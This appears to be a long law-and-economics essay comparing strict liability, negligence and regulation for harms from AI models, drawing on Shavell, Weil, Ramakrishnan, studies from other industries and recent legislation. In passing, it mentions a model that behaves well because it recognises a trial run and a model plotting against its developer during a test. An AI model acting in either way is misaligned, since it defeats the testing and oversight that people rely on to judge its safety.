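Shavell gives the example of a blasting company whose work does $5,000 of harm per job and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits. Its price should rise by $4,000, the net harm. Strict liability raises the price by $5,000, which is $1,000 too much, and negligence doesn't raise it at all, which is $4,000 too little. If h is the harm and e is the external benefit, strict liability overcharges by e and negligence undercharges by h − e, so negligence comes closer to the right price when e is more than half of h. For the model with spillover, the right charge is 12 − 15 = −3,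 so somebody should pay the developer 3. Strict liability is off by 15 and negligence by 3.

Ramakrishnan thinks AI models belong at this end of the scale, because technologies with many uses, such as computers and the internet, tend to benefit people who never pay the inventor. Even paying customers may get benefits worth far more than the price. Shavell makes this point about a railway company, which can't find out what each trip is worth to each passenger and charge accordingly.

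Weil replies that developers can often make a model safer without losing many of its benefits. Suppose a developer would earn 10 from a model before safety costs and liability, and a safety measure costs 3 and cuts the expected harm from 12 to 4. Under strict liability, the developer would still earn 10 − 3 − 4, or 3, so it buys the measure and releases the model. Weil adds that negligence requires only established safety practices, whereas strict liability also rewards a developer for inventing better ones. Strict liability therefore stops a worthwhile release only if some of the benefits go to people other than the developer and nobody can find an affordable way to reduce the harm.

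### Subsidies and refusals

Shavell argues that even then, the blasting company should pay the full $5,000 and receive a $1,000 subsidy, so that its price rises by the correct $4,000. Likewise, a subsidy of 15 for the model with spillover would bring its developer's payoff under strict liability to 13, the same as society's gain.

Weil would also subsidize AI development that benefits other people, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He argues that letting developers avoid paying for harm is also a kind of subsidy, but a poorly targeted one. In the table, the developer avoids a cost of 12 under a negligence rule whether other people gain 15 or nothing.

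Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could measure the external benefits of cars, let alone those of an AI model with thousands of uses. His better argument is that a general subsidy for AI development wouldn't stop a model from refusing useful requests.

Suppose a million people ask a model for code that finds weak points in a computer network. Most of them want to protect their own systems, but a few are thieves. Answering them all would earn the developer $10,000, bring other people $1 million in benefits and lead to $100,000 in thefts. The developer can train the model to answer these requests or refuse them.

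| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain to society | $910,000 | $0 |
| Developer's payoff under strict liability | −$90,000 | $0 |
| The same, with a fixed subsidy of $1 million | $910,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The same, with a subsidy of $1 per answer | $910,000 | $0 |
| Developer's payoff under negligence, if answering is reasonable | $10,000 | $0 |

The fixed subsidy makes the developer richer, but the developer is still $90,000 better off if the model refuses. The payment per answer works, but the government would have to set a different rate for every kind of request, and a developer could collect the money for answers that help nobody. Ramakrishnan thinks that legislators are unlikely to create such a scheme soon, and that until they do, judges have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large external benefits.

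He considers having the government reimburse developers who lose in court. But that would amount to a public compensation scheme for people injured by AI, and he sees no point in making the injured win a lawsuit before they can get paid.

The table leaves out the revenue a developer loses by refusing requests. If this model's refusals would cost the developer more than $90,000 in lost subscriptions, the developer would let it answer. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to provide useful answers that customers value highly, but not those that mostly benefit other people.

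Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence liability causes some unnecessary refusals too, because developers pay legal fees and juries make mistakes, some from hindsight bias. He would have judges dismiss weak claims early, perhaps by ruling that the developer owed no duty. Courts already do this for car dealers, who have no duty to check that a customer has a valid driving licence. Early dismissal would protect useful answers, but the more claims judges dismiss, the less reason developers have to prevent misuse.

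### A rule limited to dangerous capabilities

Strict liability for every injury in which a model played a part would also lead to results that few judges would accept. If a model taught a beginner to program so well that he could steal from a cryptocurrency account, its developer would have to pay for the theft. To avoid this, a legislature or court could apply strict liability only to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen without human help. Negligence would still apply to harm from all other capabilities, such as sending emails quickly.

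The existing law on abnormally dangerous activities doesn't fit this rule well. Courts have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case about a gun, an Oregon court held that the danger must come from the activity, not from misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts rarely impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. If judges applied that reasoning to AI, they might hold a developer strictly liable for a model on its own servers but not for one whose weights it had published, even though the published model is harder to control.

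The activity must also be uncommon. In an online reply to critics, Weil says that training frontier models is plainly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan expects this argument to weaken as more companies, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous abilities. Shavell wants courts to drop the requirement. He finds no sign of it in other countries' law and argues that the advisers who drafted an influential American summary of tort law in 1938 invented it. A legislature could avoid all these difficulties by passing a statute.

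A statute would still have to define an abnormally dangerous capability. Ramakrishnan compares three abilities: attacking a power grid without human help, finding flaws in sophisticated code and finding flaws in simple code. They differ mainly in how much harm each is likely to do, which negligence law is designed to weigh.

That is a fair criticism of a list of forbidden abilities, but a statute could base liability on the disaster instead. California's law on frontier AI already defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A legislature could make developers strictly liable for disasters above a certain size, however their models contributed to them. Judges would have to measure the harm, as they routinely do, but would not have to classify the model.

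This would solve the problem of definition but not the problem of external benefits. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same ability helps both attackers who break into computers and defenders who repair them. Ramakrishnan suggests that once many such models exist, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, though he says nobody yet knows which side AI will favour. Even a narrow strict liability rule would make the developer pay for the attacks without crediting it for the repairs.

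### Medical advice and catastrophes

The objection is probably strongest for medical advice. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions about symptoms for $1 each. Thanks to its answers, ten people get treatment in time to save their lives, and one person dies after receiving a plausible but wrong diagnosis. If each life is worth $10 million, the chatbot does $100 million of good and $10 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer would earn $100,000 and owe $10 million.

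In principle, it could raise its price by $100 a question to cover the damages, since the average answer brings $1,000 of benefit. But few people would pay $100 for a chatbot's opinion, so the developer would probably train the chatbot to tell them to see a doctor. It has no easy way to keep the ten good answers and remove the bad one, because it doesn't know in advance which is which. (Ramakrishnan would treat a chatbot that invents plainly false medical facts differently. He thinks it plausible that the developer should pay for the harm without any proof of fault.)

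A developer can refuse dangerous requests about pathogens and still answer nearly everything else. Few people legitimately need help making a virus deadlier, and the developer could give verified laboratories separate access. If strict liability led to some unnecessary refusals, they would do little harm compared with an epidemic. The objection is therefore weak for pathogens. It is stronger for cyberattacks, because many people need the same help for defence.

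When a model might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own, no single request creates the danger. The developer must therefore decide whether to release the model at all, and withholding it would lose all its benefits. But Ramakrishnan's argument about refusals doesn't apply to this decision, and a subsidy for the release could in principle correct the developer's incentive. The subsidy would be hard to estimate, since somebody would have to value everything the model might do for other people.

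The size of a catastrophe also affects whether liability deters too much, because developers can't pay for the largest ones. The developer with $200 billion in the earlier example expects to pay only $2 billion for a model whose expected harm is $50 billion. Suppose the model is worth $20 billion to the developer and $60 billion to other people, so that releasing it gives society an expected net gain of $30 billion. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would withhold the model, but this one would release it. It would also release the model if nobody else benefited, and society's expected net loss would then be $30 billion.

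Critics therefore can't argue both that ordinary damages would be too small to deter this developer and that they would deter it too much. Its limited assets already act as a large, poorly targeted subsidy. The over-deterrence objection applies fully only to reforms that would make the developer bear close to the full $50 billion, such as Weil's punitive damages for near misses or very large insurance requirements.

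### What liability did to other industries

Complaints that American liability law is too harsh predate modern AI, and Dean Ball's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* traces some of the history behind them. In 1990 the business scholar Michael Porter called product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". The evidence suggests he was right about some extreme cases but wrong about the average company.

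In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They estimated that liability costs, at their average level, raised spending on research and development relative to company size by 15%. Companies with low to moderate liability costs introduced more new products as those costs rose, but very high costs had the opposite effect. Liability costs were more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes, which would be expected if companies were designing safer products to avoid lawsuits. However, the study compared companies at one point in time, so the link may instead arise because inventive companies make riskier products and therefore pay more for insurance.

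The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have better evidence, because they studied changes in the law. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019) summarises their 2017 study of American states that made it harder to sue doctors for malpractice. These states then produced significantly fewer patents for medical devices than other states. Doctors who fear lawsuits want equipment that prevents injuries, so a moderate threat of being sued can create a market for safer inventions. But these doctors used the devices rather than making them, so the study doesn't show how manufacturers would have responded to more lawsuits against themselves.

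The 2019 paper is about a much more severe shock. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Makers of silicone breast implants had similar troubles at about the same time, and their suppliers also faced lawsuits. Over the next few years, large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of other permanent implants, such as heart valves.

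Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could buy materials elsewhere. This makes it less likely that patients had simply lost interest in implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but did not subtract the cost of any injuries the devices would have caused.

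DuPont's own innovation did not decline, because implants were a tiny part of its business. This is also why suppliers left the implant market so readily, since a company will abandon a market where it earns little and could lose a great deal, even if its customers there can't manage without it. Galasso and Luo expect the same danger in AI, where many start-ups depend on a few large suppliers and would go bankrupt if they had to pay large damages.

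Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves, following 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced a large group of lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that kind. Rivals selling the same kind of device also slowed down, but by less. The slowdown didn't spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the litigation did. The companies filed as many patents as before, and their later devices were less likely to be linked to deaths and injuries.

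This is reassuring about lasting damage, but the litigation took an average of seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. One possible cause of the delay is that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because in some states the plaintiff may be able to use the change as evidence that the original was defective. An AI developer facing a suit might delay a safety improvement for the same reason.

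Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as an example of an extremely valuable product that lawsuits drove from the market. They fit the theory well, since each vaccination also protects other people who don't pay for it. In 1986 Congress limited suits against the manufacturers of childhood vaccines and set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by the vaccines without proof of fault. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor whom he cites, credits the protection from liability with reviving the market. Research flourished, several new vaccines won approval and prices partly stabilised.

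A 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein found 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines after three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable. One was the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which limited manufacturers' liability. The others recommended or paid for vaccination, so the figure doesn't show how much difference liability made. The Act also replaced an unpredictable cost with a predictable one rather than removing it, which suggests that the uncertainty may have been as damaging as the expense.

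Small aircraft are a more doubtful case. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 planes for private and business use in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits over planes that were often decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna, which had stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, started again, and the industry's deliveries roughly tripled by 2000. But high fuel prices, recession and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales in the 1980s, and the economy grew strongly after 1994. Liability for old planes probably contributed to the decline, but it was unlikely to have been the main cause, because deliveries never came close to their earlier peak after the Act.

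### AI releases in 2025 and 2026

Nobody has produced comparable figures for AI developers. The best evidence that lawsuits have changed a product comes from companion chatbots. In November 2025, Character.AI, which was facing suits over harm to teenagers, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Several developers now also watch for signs of distress in users. These companies also faced pressure from regulators and the press, so it's hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed.

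Medical advice gives less support to the fear that lawsuits will drive developers out of useful markets. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* sued in August 2025, and other suits followed. In January 2026, with these suits pending, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which helps people with questions about their own health. Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its models should behave, contrasts frank and useful information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". Developers recognise the temptation to be too cautious, but so far the demand for medical answers seems to have outweighed it. However, they make these choices mostly under negligence law, so the launch is weak evidence of what they would do under strict liability.

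Developers have restricted some of their models' most dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on certain topics to a less capable model. OpenAI requires users to verify their identity before they can use its models for some high-risk cybersecurity work. Both companies cite the danger of misuse as the reason for these limits, and neither case shows that liability was the reason. But both show that a developer can restrict a dangerous capability without withholding the whole model, which weakens the over-deterrence objection as it applies to catastrophic misuse.

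### Small companies and open-weight developers

Lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins them. Viscusi reports that the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year on a successful defence. A bill of that size would be minor for a large technology company, but it would take 30% of the money of a start-up that had raised $5 million. Viscusi also cites a 1990 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which found that the United States had fallen ten years behind Europe in developing contraceptives, partly because of liability.

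Strict liability favours large companies when lawsuits are frequent and affordable, but it favours small ones when a single disaster would bankrupt a company of any size. A developer with $2 billion can lose only a hundredth as much in such a disaster as one with $200 billion, so it has less reason to hold back a dangerous model. Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, but it might keep careful start-ups out of the market as well.

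The implant makers, by contrast, lost their suppliers. A start-up that builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model could lose its supplier too. If the chatbot kills someone and the start-up can't pay, the family will sue the large developer, which may then ban medical uses of its model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks holding the original developer strictly liable for the university's mistake would discourage developers from sharing their models for such purposes.

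Congress solved the implant makers' problem by protecting suppliers from liability. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested something similar for AI, with liability falling on specific applications and not on the general models underneath them. But DuPont's plastic was an ordinary material, and the danger came from what Vitek did with it. A model's ability to plan a cyberattack or deceive its users may come from its original training, and a start-up that builds on the model may be unable to remove it. Ng's rule would suit the case of the careless university, but for catastrophic risks it would excuse the company best able to prevent the harm. Weil's proposal avoids this by making each company strictly liable only if its own step was abnormally dangerous.

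The objection applies best to developers that publish their models' weights. They may earn little from people who use the model, while outsiders gain a great deal. Independent researchers can study how the model works inside, which they usually can't do through a developer's online service, and smaller companies can compete without training their own models. But the developer can't correct a flaw in copies that people have already downloaded.

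Suppose the developer earns only 2 from publishing a model, others gain 23 and the expected harm is 12. Society gains 13, as in the first example, but a strictly liable developer would lose 10. In practice it might publish anyway, because harm from a published model is hard to trace. If victims could trace only a tenth of the harm, the developer would expect to pay 1.2 and come out 0.8 ahead, whether or not the model benefited anyone else.

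Legislators can protect small developers with a size threshold like the one in Rhode Island's first bill, which would have exempted most start-ups that train their own models. But because that bill also covered copies of a model, a large company that published its model's weights could in some cases have been strictly liable for harm caused by a stranger's copy years later.

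## Regulation before harm as the alternative

A developer about to publish its model's weights can't know how a jury will judge that decision years later. A regulator could settle the question in advance by listing tests the model must pass or refusing permission. Most critics of liability for AI catastrophes want some such regulation, and they can draw on a comparison of regulation and liability that economists have used for forty years.

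Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each costs to run. He suggests that societies have mostly chosen sensibly between them, leaving everyday accidents to tort law and regulating serious dangers to health and the environment.

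Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of a man chopping down a tree in his back garden. No regulator could know how likely that tree is to hit his neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to let him decide and make him pay if he gets it wrong. By contrast, driving explosives through a tunnel is plainly dangerous, and an explosion could easily cost more than the driver owns, so it makes sense to regulate it in advance.

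### Four tests applied to frontier AI

Developers know far more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. But this knowledge helps only if developers gain by acting on it. Suppose one developer's model could do $1 trillion of harm and another's could do $10 trillion. Each developer has $200 billion and could buy a safety measure that cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The measure is worth $5 billion to society in the first case and $50 billion in the second. Under strict liability, it is worth only $1 billion to either developer, because both would lose everything in a disaster. Even if the second developer knows that its model is ten times as dangerous, it has no financial reason to spend more on safety than the first.

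Regulators may also know things that developers don't. Shavell extends his model to a danger that is common to a whole industry and that only the regulator can measure. If the danger is much greater than companies believe, regulation can do better than liability. A government with secret intelligence about terrorists' attempts to make weapons might be in this position.

Developers' limited assets favour regulation, because a company must run a required test however little money it has. A company can also be too poor to pay a fine, but the expected fine only has to exceed what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose the test costs $50 million and inspectors catch four out of five companies that skip it. A $65 million fine would then make skipping the test cost more on average than running it. A start-up with $2 billion could pay that fine but not the damages from a $5 trillion disaster.

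Regulation also has the advantage when an injurer might escape a lawsuit. An inspector can find out whether a developer tested its model even if nobody has traced a computer worm to that developer or sued it.

Liability has some advantage in running costs, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas regulators must check companies all the time. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* treats this as a reason to leave very unlikely events to tort law. But lawsuits are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

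The saving matters little when the harm could be catastrophic. If supervising frontier developers cost $500 million a year, including the developers' own expenses, it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Weil's plan would also lose part of the saving, because insurers would have to examine developers before anyone was hurt.

Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied the same four tests to a much smaller harm. In his example, a lawyer asks ChatGPT what rights the buyer of a stolen phone has, gets a wrong answer and puts it in a court brief, which damages the client's case. The next table compares Sarel's conclusions with those for a catastrophe.

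| | Wrong answer harms a lawyer's client | Model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Favours liability | Favours liability, but less if the developer can't pay |
| Whether the developer can pay | Favours liability if the developer is rich enough | Favours regulation |
| Whether the developer might escape a lawsuit | Favours regulation | Favours regulation |
| Cost of running the system | Favours liability | Favours liability slightly |

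Sarel's overall preference for liability doesn't carry over to catastrophes, mainly because a developer that could compensate a disappointed client couldn't cover the damage from a pandemic.

### Using liability and regulation together

Shavell's 1983 model also shows why a country might want both regulation and liability. Each person in the model knows how much harm he could do, but the regulator knows only the range of possible harms. It therefore has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safest people and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability lets each person adjust his care to his own risk, but he takes too little care if he might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

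If h is the harm a person could do, y his assets and q the chance that a victim sues, he chooses a level of care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

This is the judgment-proof model with one added variable, q, the chance of a suit. In Shavell's example, people could do anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, with every amount equally common. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for someone who could do the average harm of $55,000. The table shows what happens when people are also liable.

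| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy if only one is available | Best standard if people are also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top two rows, the best policy combines regulation and liability. The most dangerous people spend more than the standard requires because they fear lawsuits, so the regulator can lower the standard and stop making the safest people waste money. In the bottom row, liability adds nothing to regulation because the threat of lawsuits is too weak to make anyone spend more than the standard requires.

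In the bottom row, the most dangerous people still expect to pay 30% of the harm they do. A frontier developer with $200 billion that causes a $5 trillion disaster would pay only 4%, even if a lawsuit were certain. But the same developer could pay in full for a small fraud or a damaged hospital network, so lawsuits would still make it more careful about those. The model therefore supports regulation for the largest harms and a combination of regulation and liability for the rest.

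The model favors regulation by assuming that the regulator knows the range of possible harms and how much each precaution reduces the risk. For a speculative risk, the regulator may set the standard at the wrong level.

Later papers gave further reasons to combine liability with regulation. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that negligence liability alone works badly under uncertainty and that regulation can correct this. Like Shavell, they found that the regulatory standard should be lower when combined with liability than when used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment of the same title, found that the argument needed one more assumption, which they considered mild.

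Money also can't fully compensate people who die. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, show that when compensation is only partial and victims can affect their exposure to the danger, the best policy may combine a negligence rule with regulation. This result is directly relevant to disasters that kill people, but less so if the victims could not have avoided them.

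Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose a different combination of regulation and liability for cases where society gains more from an innovation than the company does. They argue that it can then be worth gathering information about risky companies in advance and using it to set standards. Companies that comply would face smaller damages or, in some situations, none.

Sarel is less confident that combining regulation with liability is better than using one alone. A regulator might relax because it expects lawsuits to keep companies careful. If following the rules protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have no reason to do more, even when doing more would be cheap. If breaking the rules automatically made a company liable, it might follow a rule even when compliance cost more than the harm prevented. Liability would also raise prices and might drive small companies out of the market.

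In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a case where developers disagree about the risks of AI and the regulator can't see what each of them believes. Under these assumptions, a tax on the expected harm fails to produce the best outcome. In their solution, the regulator decides whether a new system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial first. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

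Their result concerns taxes, but the effect of liability also depends on what each developer believes, because an overconfident developer doesn't expect to pay damages. A trial run helps only if it can reveal the danger. A model that behaved well because it recognised the trial run would pass, and some accidents might happen before the trial run ended.

### The critics' case for acting first

Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and tort law, but would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Besides the problems of causation and bankruptcy, they point out that tort law develops slowly. Courts can clarify a rule only when a suitable case reaches them, and a final judgment can come several years or even decades after a claim is filed. Most viable claims settle first, leaving other developers without a ruling to follow.

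*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first important suits over a chatbot, shows how this happens. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025. In January 2026, Ramakrishnan notes, news broke that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle it and four related cases. Other companies learned that such a claim could survive an early challenge, but not what a jury would have considered reasonable care. The threat of a long and expensive lawsuit can still encourage caution, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge, but developers can't learn from it which precautions to take.

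Liability also has difficulty with harm spread thinly among many people. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $50 from each of two million people. The total loss is $100 million, but no victim would hire a lawyer over $50. Victims can sometimes combine their claims, but this is harder when they live in different states. A regulator could act on the whole $100 million loss.

Judges sometimes limit damages for enormous harms because they consider unlimited liability unfair or bad for society. A developer could therefore avoid paying for part of a disaster even if it had the money. A regulator's minimum standard also applies to every developer, however small the developer thinks the danger is.

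Van der Merwe and colleagues still see uses for tort law. Regulators may know too little or act too slowly, and companies may gain influence over them. Courts can consider each accident on its facts, and judges in fifty states would be harder to lobby than a single agency. Lawsuits also add to the penalty for breaking a safety rule, which is useful when inspectors can't easily detect violations.

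Schwarcz and Wolff would start with a reporting rule rather than a safety standard. Companies would report their risks, safeguards and incidents, so that governments and insurers could learn which precautions work. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require. A reporting rule is easier to write because the regulator only needs to know what to ask.

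Schwarcz and Wolff draw this lesson from cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. In October 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff expected the reporting to begin in 2026. They think it could have started twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't assumed that companies and their insurers would collect the information themselves.

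Reports will probably provide more information about common failures than about catastrophes, because they can't show the frequency of something that has never happened. But they could reveal warning signs that wouldn't lead to punitive damages under Weil's proposal because nobody was hurt, such as a model plotting against its developer during a test.

### Ramakrishnan's change of mind

Ramakrishnan has changed his view of how soon regulation is needed. In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he argued that detailed government rules might be premature because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In the meantime, he wanted to build on tort law.

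In the conclusion to his 2026 article, he writes that relying mainly on liability and other penalties after the fact will become increasingly untenable as models grow more dangerous. In a footnote citing his earlier article, he explains the change by saying that our understanding of AI safety is still poor, but highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

Only one of his two reasons for waiting therefore still holds, which is that poor understanding is a good reason to avoid detailed safety rules. But he now proposes a duty to investigate risks, with independent checks, and that duty doesn't depend on knowing which safeguards work. In 2025 he and Dean Ball wrote that finding out how large the risks are is arguably the main task of regulation for now.

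Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a wide range of possible rules. At a minimum, developers might have to disclose important facts about their riskiest activities, including training, safety tests and the use of powerful models inside the company, and to report when a model seemed to have acquired a dangerous ability. At most, the government might supervise developers as closely as it supervises nuclear plants.

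### Weil's replies

Weil argues that regulators can't avoid the estimate that makes his punitive damages difficult to set. To decide how strict a rule should be, they need some view of how much harm it would prevent, and unlike a jury, they must form that view before any system has failed.

This is true, but a regulator often needs a less precise answer than a jury, which always needs a specific figure to award punitive damages under Weil's formula. Suppose the regulator is as uncertain as the jury in the drug trial and thinks the expected harm could be anywhere from $220 million to $18 billion. A new test that would remove a tenth of the risk is then worth between $22 million and $1.8 billion. If the test costs $10 million, the regulator can require it without narrowing the range. If it costs $200 million, the regulator must narrow the range to know whether the test is worth requiring.

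Weil expects developers facing liability to adopt the cheap and obviously useful precautions anyway. A developer that could pay for all the harm would adopt them. But a developer with $200 billion would pay only a fifth of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the expected harm is at the bottom of the range, the $10 million test would reduce this developer's expected liability by at most $4.4 million, which is less than the test costs. A rule requiring such precautions would therefore still be useful for developers that couldn't pay for all the harm.

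Weil adds that because nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, no regulator could write rules that would ensure safety, other than a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Rules can make companies follow established practices, but some rules will be too strict, others too lax, and a few may do harm. He therefore expects regulation to suppress more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk.

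His argument is strong against a detailed rulebook. It is weaker against reporting duties and outside testing, which are ways to find out what makes a model safe. It is also weak against licensing, because a regulator can withhold permission when a developer can't show that a model is safe, even if the regulator doesn't know how to fix it. Licensing could block useful models too, but if nobody knows how to make a model safe, liability can only encourage the developer to hold it back or look for a solution.

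Weil's best reason for preferring strict liability is that it encourages developers to search for better safeguards, whereas a developer that already follows every regulation gains nothing under those rules by inventing one. Shavell gives research as an example of something courts would struggle to include in a negligence standard, which supports Weil's preference for strict liability over negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues also see this advantage of strict liability, but say that negligence encourages some effort beyond the rules because courts compare companies with the best practice in their industry.

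A developer's assets limit this reward, just as they limit the reward for buying a safety measure. If a developer has $200 billion, research that halves a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster is again worth only $1 billion to it, unless insurance or punitive damages for near misses make the developer bear more of the risk.

### Limits that Weil accepts

Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that even a good liability rule wouldn't lead developers to fund enough safety research. Such research is a public good, meaning that one company can use a result without leaving less for others, and it is hard to stop others from using it. Suppose the research in the last example costs $1.5 billion and would save each of five similar developers $1 billion in expected liability. Together they would save $5 billion, but no developer would pay for the research alone, and each would prefer a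 rival to do so. Weil suggests funding it through prizes, public subsidies and private donations.

A race in which the winner takes most of the market may distort developers' decisions in ways that neither liability nor research funding corrects. In his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, Weil suggests that exemptions from competition law and agreements between countries might slow such a race. Regulation could also help, because a rule that delays every developer equally puts none of them at a disadvantage, though a national rule wouldn't delay foreign rivals.

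Strict rules in one country may also lead developers to move elsewhere. A foreign developer would still be liable for injuring Americans, but the victims might be unable to collect if the developer had few assets in the United States. Weil thinks a treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's court judgments would do a lot to solve this, but admits it may not be practical. Domestic regulation has a similar weakness. A regulator could ban a foreign company's online service, but would find it much harder to stop people from using model weights they had already downloaded.

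Liability has little influence on governments, which the law often protects from lawsuits. Even without that protection, Weil says, officials respond more to politics than to the prospect of paying damages. The threat of lawsuits would therefore deter the leading developers much less if a government took them over. He notes that most forms of regulation would have the same problem.

The risk that a foreign state will steal a model is a better argument for government action before harm occurs. Even a developer that is liable for what thieves do with its model may be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service out of its computers, and higher damages wouldn't give it that ability. Weil accepts that some security rules, together with direct help from the government, may be justified.

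These concessions support a mix of policies more than they support regulation alone. Rules and government help might protect a model from theft, but research requires funding, and binding foreign developers would take a treaty.

### What lawmakers have chosen

California's legislature tried to combine liability with regulation in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the law, seeking up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that harmed people or property. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

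A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to report their models' risks and the safeguards they use. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said that the first was more about liability and the second more about transparency. Schwarcz and Wolff consider the change wise. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

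Senate Bill 53 caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The cap does not apply to damages in ordinary lawsuits. A penalty this small may not persuade a company to report its own failures. If disclosing an incident would expose a developer to $50 million in lawsuits, the developer would save money by hiding the incident and paying the penalty. It might still report the incident to protect its reputation, or to avoid the risk that a jury would learn what it had hidden.

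Legislators have been more willing to rely on lawsuits for harms from companion chatbots than for AI catastrophes. In 2025 California gave people the right to sue over certain injuries from these products. Another new state law stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Shavell's tests help explain the difference. A family usually knows which chatbot a teenager was using and the company may well be able to pay, but neither is likely to be true of a catastrophe.

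The proposals of late 2026 go well beyond reporting requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

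Inside evaluators would give the government some of the information that Weil says regulators lack. A compulsory wait also requires less knowledge than a detailed safety rule, though it helps only if somebody uses the time to find and fix problems. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". That risk is real when an industry leader helps write the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues regard it as a reason to keep tort law alongside regulation rather than to avoid regulating.

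A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which *Politico* published in October 2026, would have given the government less power. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. That test is hard to meet for a serious but unlikely danger. For example, a judge might not call the 0.2% risk in Weil's drug trial imminent. Safety advocates also objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate provision that would have overridden some state laws.

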